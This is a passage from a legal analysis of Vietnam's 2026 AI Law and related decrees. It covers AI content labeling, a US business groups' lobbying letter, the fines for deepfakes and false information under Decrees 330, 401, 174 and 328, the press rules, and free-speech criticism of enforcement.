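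MoST is also responsible for issuing and updating technical guidance on labels and notices. This guidance cannot add procedures, business conditions or obligations to those in the decree, Vietnam Law Magazine reports. MoST could therefore recommend C2PA or give examples of good labels, but it could not use the guidance to bring back the draft's compulsory formats. The law firms' summaries from May and early June do not mention that any guidance has been issued. Companies should check with the ministry for later changes to the guidance and the portal.

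### The US business groups' letter

On 20 May 2026, five US business groups asked Prime Minister Lê Minh Hưng to revise the decree. The signatories were the American Chamber of Commerce in Hanoi, BSA, the Information Technology Industry Council, the US Chamber of Commerce and the US-ASEAN Business Council. Their letter, BSA's *Quan ngại của Cộng đồng Doanh nghiệp Hoa Kỳ* (2026), argues that strict rules could slow investment and fit poorly with US-Vietnam trade talks. It also makes several requests about labels and deadlines.

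The groups wanted to let companies use invisible watermarks and signed metadata instead of visible labels, with C2PA as a reference standard. The decree already appears to accept these methods for technical marking. But replacing the visible label with them would be difficult without changing the law, because Article 11(4) requires a label that people can easily recognize.

The groups argued that invisible methods last longer and are harder to tamper with, while visible labels are easy to crop out and people stop noticing them over time. The durability argument is reasonable for good watermarks but weak for metadata, which often disappears on upload. BSA had also warned in February that visible labels could make people trust anything unlabeled. That is a real risk, but invisible marks create a similar one if people treat a missing mark as proof of authenticity. The two methods work better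 together, since the label informs viewers and the mark helps investigators if someone removes the label.

The request for an exemption where AI use is obvious is stronger. Viewers learn nothing new from a label on a singing cartoon version of a president, and too many such labels could lead people to ignore useful ones. The draft's fiction exemption would have covered much of this content. The Government also seems willing to create exemptions by decree, since Article 11(4) has no exception for internal use and Decree 142 adds one. Deciding what is obvious is difficult, because a clip that adults recognize as a joke may fool children or people who see it without its original caption.

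The groups also asked the Government to make whoever publishes the content responsible for the label, rather than the AI system's provider or deployer, arguing that AI companies cannot monitor every prompt or know where the output will appear. The decree already largely does this, since it makes those who release content to the public responsible for disclosure. But the request refers to users who post content and does not limit this to professional use, so read literally, it would extend labeling to private individuals, whom Article 11 leaves out.

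Another request was to adjust technical marking to the technical and financial capacity of providers and deployers. The law firms do not report any lighter rule for small companies. The open choice of methods helps somewhat, because a small provider can adopt the public C2PA standard instead of inventing its own watermark.

The groups asked for 18 to 24 months from the law's start for systems not yet in operation, which would set the deadline for new systems between 1 September 2027 and 1 March 2028. Most older systems must comply by 1 March 2027, so a chatbot launched in 2026 could have up to a year longer than one launched in 2025. The groups reasonably complained that makers of products nearly ready when the law took effect had to comply before the Government had published the details. A shorter period counted from the decree's publication would address this without favoring new systems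 over old ones. Either change would probably require the National Assembly to amend Article 35.

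## Fines, press rules and cybersecurity law, July to December 2026

In early December 2026, nine months after the AI Law took effect, the authorities apparently could not fine anyone for a missing interaction notice, technical mark or label. Article 29 leaves the fines to the Government. Decree 330, which sets penalties for cybersecurity and personal data violations, contains no such fine. Decree 401, on the digital technology industry, might contain one, but it does not apply until 22 December. Publishers face more immediate risks from the rules on the press and on false content, which can prohibit a deepfake even if it is correctly labeled.

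### Fines for missing notices and labels

The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026) took effect on 19 August, the day the Government issued it. None of its 82 articles sets a fine for a missing AI notice, mark or label. Article 37 does set a fine of 20 to 30 million dong for unlabeled advertising emails and messages, and Article 31 sets one of 25 to 50 million dong for digital products that lack a warning about content harmful to children (100 million dong is roughly $3,800).

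Article 67, which covers AI systems that process personal data, comes closest. An organization can be fined 50 to 70 million dong if it does not explain how an automated algorithm works and how it affects people's rights, or if it does not classify the system by risk in order to protect personal data. The authorities could use this article against a bank if its chatbot rejects loan requests based on account data without explanation, but not merely because customers mistook the chatbot for a human clerk.

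It is unclear whether Decree 401 penalizes missing AI labels. The decree takes effect on 22 December, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026). Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) gives its maximum fines as 100 million dong for individuals and 200 million for organizations. Hạ Chi's *Làm giả hồ sơ để hưởng ưu đãi công nghệ số* (2026) highlights fines for companies that give false information to obtain state incentives. Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) lists penalties for AI violations among its keywords, which suggests that the decree covers some AI breaches, but not necessarily missing labels. The Law on Digital Technology Industry lost its labeling rule in March, so a labeling fine would have to be based on the AI Law. Companies can check the decree's articles for a labeling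 fine before it takes effect.

Even if Decree 401 covers labels, its maximum fine for organizations is 200 million dong, a tenth of the flat ceiling in the November 2025 bill. A fine of that size would matter to a small studio, but a multinational advertiser could treat it as a minor expense.

Decree 401 is also unlikely to apply to earlier violations. Decree 330 leaves these to the rules in force when they happened, unless its own rules are more lenient. If Decree 401 does the same, a company that removed an unlabeled deepfake in November is unlikely to be penalized under it. A company that still has the video online on 22 December is at greater risk, because Article 11 requires the label for as long as the deployer supplies the content.

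### Stricter rules for the press

News organizations have had additional AI rules since 1 July 2026, under Press Law No. 126/2025/QH15 and Decree 237. They must label AI content, including text, that could mislead the public, and a person must approve AI content before publication. The rules also ban fabricated people and unauthorized cloning of a face or voice.

The labeling rule adds the least, since Article 11 already requires a public notice for AI text that could mislead people about events or persons. The human approval rule is a larger change. A property company may publish an AI-written market report that no employee has read, as long as it gives any required notice, but a newspaper may not. Unlike in the EU, the editor's approval does not replace the label.

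The bans are the strictest of these rules because they apply even to labeled content. Suppose a newspaper illustrates an article about rising rents with an AI-generated photograph of a tenant who does not exist. A clear notice would be enough under Article 11, but the picture appears to be unlawful under the press rules whatever the caption says. Similarly, a newspaper that uses a clone of a well-known presenter's voice to read its articles aloud needs authorization as well as a label.

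A separate decree on media penalties took effect on the same day. DTiNews' *Vietnam issues decree penalising unauthorised sharing of media content* (2026) reports that media organizations can be penalized for opening social media accounts without notifying the authorities. This decree is the first place to check for any fine attached to the AI press rules, since neither Decree 330 nor the title of Decree 401 concerns journalism.

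### Rules on false and harmful content

Even if a provider or deployer discloses under Article 11 that content came from AI, content law may still prohibit publishing it. For example, a false report that a bank has collapsed can be illegal whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, with or without an AI label.

Decree 174, which covers telecommunications, information technology and other fields, took effect on 1 July 2026. It sharply increased fines for illegal content compared with the previous decree, from 2020, according to Hạo Thiên's *Compared to the old regulations, how will the penalty level*. Social media users risk fines of 20 to 30 million dong for false, distorted or defamatory posts that harm someone's reputation, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam sets fines up to 50 million VND for fake news*. The fine is 30 to 50 million dong if false information causes public panic or disrupts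 state agencies, as VOV's *Vietnam sets fines up to VND50 million for fake news* reports. The authorities can also order users to remove posts and have accounts or groups blocked, according to the Dong Nai Department of Science and Technology's *New regulations on liabilities in social media usage*.

The current Cybersecurity Law, No. 116/2025/QH15, took effect on the same day as Decree 174. The National Assembly had passed it on 10 December 2025, together with the AI Law, as Duane Morris' *Vietnam* (2026) notes. The law has provisions on deepfakes, and Decree 330 sets fines for breaches in its field. These are the ones most likely to matter for AI-generated content:

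| Conduct | Article of Decree 330 | Individuals (million dong) | Organizations (million dong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forging a face or voice with AI to pass an account check unlawfully | 34 | 30–50 | 60–100 |
| Creating or sharing fake information that affects security and order | 9 | 10–20 | 20–40 |
| Sharing inappropriate content that affects the dignity of leaders or national symbols | 9 | 10–20 | 20–40 |
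| Spreading untruthful or unverified information that affects others' rights and the online information environment | 11 | 10–20 | 20–40 |
| Using an AI system in order to infringe someone's honor, dignity or property | 67 | 35–50 | 70–100 |

The word "deepfake" appears only in Article 34, which covers using a synthetic face to get into another person's account through a banking app. It does not cover publishing a deepfake. The fines in Articles 9 and 11 do not distinguish AI content from other content. Article 67 does, but it is one of the decree's personal data protection rules, so it probably applies only when the system processes personal data, such as a victim's photographs.

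These rules also apply to private individuals, who have no labeling duties under Article 11. A student who makes a fake video to humiliate a teacher could face a fine of 35 to 50 million dong under Article 67. If the video is misleading but harms nobody, these fines probably do not apply either.

The decrees overlap, and the size of a fine can depend on which one the authorities choose. A false post that damages a shopkeeper's reputation could cost its author 20 to 30 million dong under Decree 174, but only 10 to 20 million under Article 11 of Decree 330. Decree 330 takes priority for cybersecurity violations, unless the act breaches duties in another specialized field. A false post on a social network could fit either description. Decree 330 does not repeal the overlapping parts of Decree 174, so the authorities will have to decide case by case which decree applies.

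The new Law on Data Security adds a ban on AI-driven manipulation. The fines in Decree 363, in force since 11 November 2026, do not clearly apply to this ban, because Andersen's *Law Digest 2026* (2026) describes them as penalties under the older Law on Data of November 2024.

### Removal orders and the official "fake news" label

Article 29 of Decree 330 requires social networks to remove illegal content within 24 hours of a request from the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity force, or within six hours in urgent cases that threaten national security. Duane Morris' *Lawyer in Vietnam Dr. Oliver Massmann interview with Tech Policy Press* (2026) describes the removal periods more loosely, as 24 to 48 hours, and adds that platforms must verify their users' identities.

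A company that misses the deadline risks a fine of 100 to 140 million dong. A global platform can easily afford that, but the authorities can also cut off its service in Vietnam or have its app removed from app stores there. *Vietnam to block non-compliant foreign digital platforms* (Bach Duong, 2026) reports that another decree lets the authorities block foreign companies that lack a required local office or do not store required data in the country. Large platforms are probably influenced more by the threat of losing the Vietnamese market than by the fine.

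Decree 330 also makes the people who run pages and groups responsible for illegal content. Under Article 12, an individual who takes no measures to prevent or remove such content can be fined 10 to 20 million dong, or 20 to 30 million after ignoring an official request. The article does not seem to cover missing AI labels, because it concerns what a post contains, and Article 11 of the AI Law would allow the same deepfake with a label. An inspector might still argue that an unlabeled deepfake is illegal content, which would indirectly penalize the missing label.

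Since 5 October 2026 the state has also applied its own labels. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 328/2026/ND-CP prevention and combat of fake news and false information* (2026) defines fake news as untrue or only partly true information that harms certain interests, including national security, social order, reputation and the rights of individuals. Ministries and People's Committees check suspicious information in their own fields. If they conclude it is fake, they generally have 24 hours to mark it "FAKE NEWS, FALSE INFORMATION". Platforms must then look for similar posts and block them, remove them or add warnings.

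The decree expressly includes AI-generated fake news that does not yet have the official label. A publisher's own AI label doesn't change this, because it concerns only the content's origin, while the official label is a judgment that the content is false and harmful. An AI-generated video of a flood that never happened could therefore carry both labels, at least briefly. Article 12 of the decree requires platforms to block or remove content once an agency has labeled it, so viewers may rarely see the official label on the post itself.

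### A labeled parody of a minister

An AI label offers little protection, as satire shows. A comedian with an advertising-funded channel might publish an AI video in which a real minister sings an apology for the country's potholes, with the label "AI parody: the minister never sang this" on screen throughout. The comedian is a deployer and would have met the labeling duties in Article 11.

The video could still be fake news under Decree 328. The scene is untrue and labeled as such, so the classification depends on whether it harms the minister's reputation or image. The decree has no exception for satire or for labeled AI content. It also does not define "senior leader", but if the minister counts as one, a video that infringes the minister's honor belongs in the most serious class. The authorities must check that class first.

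The comedian can argue that the labeled video makes no false claim and confuses nobody, because a viewer who reads the label will not believe that the minister really sang. The label is also evidence against any accusation of deliberate deception under Article 7 of the AI Law. These arguments may persuade an official, but the decrees do not require the official to accept them.

They do not help against the rule on leaders' dignity in Article 9 of Decree 330, which applies to "inappropriate" content and does not require it to be false. The comedian therefore risks a fine of 10 to 20 million dong even though everyone recognizes the joke. The range rises to 35 to 50 million dong under Article 67 if the authorities conclude that the purpose was to infringe the minister's honor. The authorities can impose a penalty for up to one year after the violation ends, so deleting the video does not immediately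 remove the risk.

The platform has little reason to defend the comedian, since it would have 24 hours to comply with a removal request and would risk being blocked to keep one parody online. A newspaper could not publish the video without authorization to clone the minister's face and voice.

A label is therefore useful evidence in some cases, but it is not a legal defense. This creates strange incentives, because a company that publishes an unlabeled, flattering deepfake of the same minister breaks Article 11 but apparently faces no financial penalty until at least 22 December, while the comedian who labels a mocking one could have to pay.

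### Fraud prevention and free speech

The Government presents the stricter rules as protection against deception. In May 2026 the Ministry of Public Security, citing growing abuse online, proposed tougher penalties for people who use AI and deepfakes to create and spread false content, according to Việt Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026). Parts of Decree 330 serve this aim by penalizing people for using forged faces and voices in account checks, selling bank accounts and opening them with false identities, all of which are useful to scammers.

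Critics see the rules as a threat to free speech. AsiaNews' *Vietnam's new anti-fake news decree includes fines of up to US$ 1,900* (2026) calls Decree 174 a further crackdown on freedom of expression. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, objects in *Vietnam's Decree 330 Powers Online Crackdown* (2026) that Decree 330 lets commune-level officials impose fines of up to 100 million dong. The Vietnamese's *Commune Police Granted Power to Fine Up to 100 Million Đồng* (2026) raises the same concern about police at the lowest level of government.

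The critics' figure is correct as the most a commune police chief may fine an organization for one cybersecurity violation. The limit for an individual is half that. Under Decree 330, an individual can be fined 10 to 20 million dong for a "distorted" post about a state agency. For breaches of personal data rules, however, the same police chief can impose up to half the maximum fine. Where the ordinary ceiling of 3 billion dong applies, that could mean 1.5 billion dong for an organization, far more than the critics' figure.

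The wording of the rules supports the critics more than the size of the fines does. Decree 330 does not define "inappropriate" or "distorted", and Decree 328 lets a People's Committee decide whether a claim about a matter it manages is fake. If a resident posts that a commune has mishandled flood relief, the body being criticized could judge the post. Decree 328 provides for complaints and the removal of incorrect labels, but does not require a court or another independent body to review the post first. The rule on leaders' dignity is also hard to justify as fraud prevention, since it applies even when nobody is deceived.

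### Enforcement so far

The reported penalties against individuals were for false information, not missing labels. Hanoi police fined a woman in March 2026 for false information on social media, VietNamNet reports. Police in Quynh Thang commune, Nghe An province, fined a man 7.5 million dong for sharing false information, according to Lao Động's *Providing and sharing false information on social networks is fined*. Both cases came before July, so they fell under the older content rules rather than Decree 174 or Decree 330, and neither was brought under the AI Law.

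Lao Động's *Revoking 65 social media licenses, blocking 690 violating games* (2026) reports that authorities also fined three social networks and one news aggregation site a total of 185 million dong, in four decisions, in the first half of the year. Local authorities reported more than 300 violations involving online information in the same period, nearly ten times as many as a year earlier. An inspector who found an unlabeled deepfake in those months had good reason to treat it as false information if possible, because the content rules carried fines and Article 11 apparently did not.
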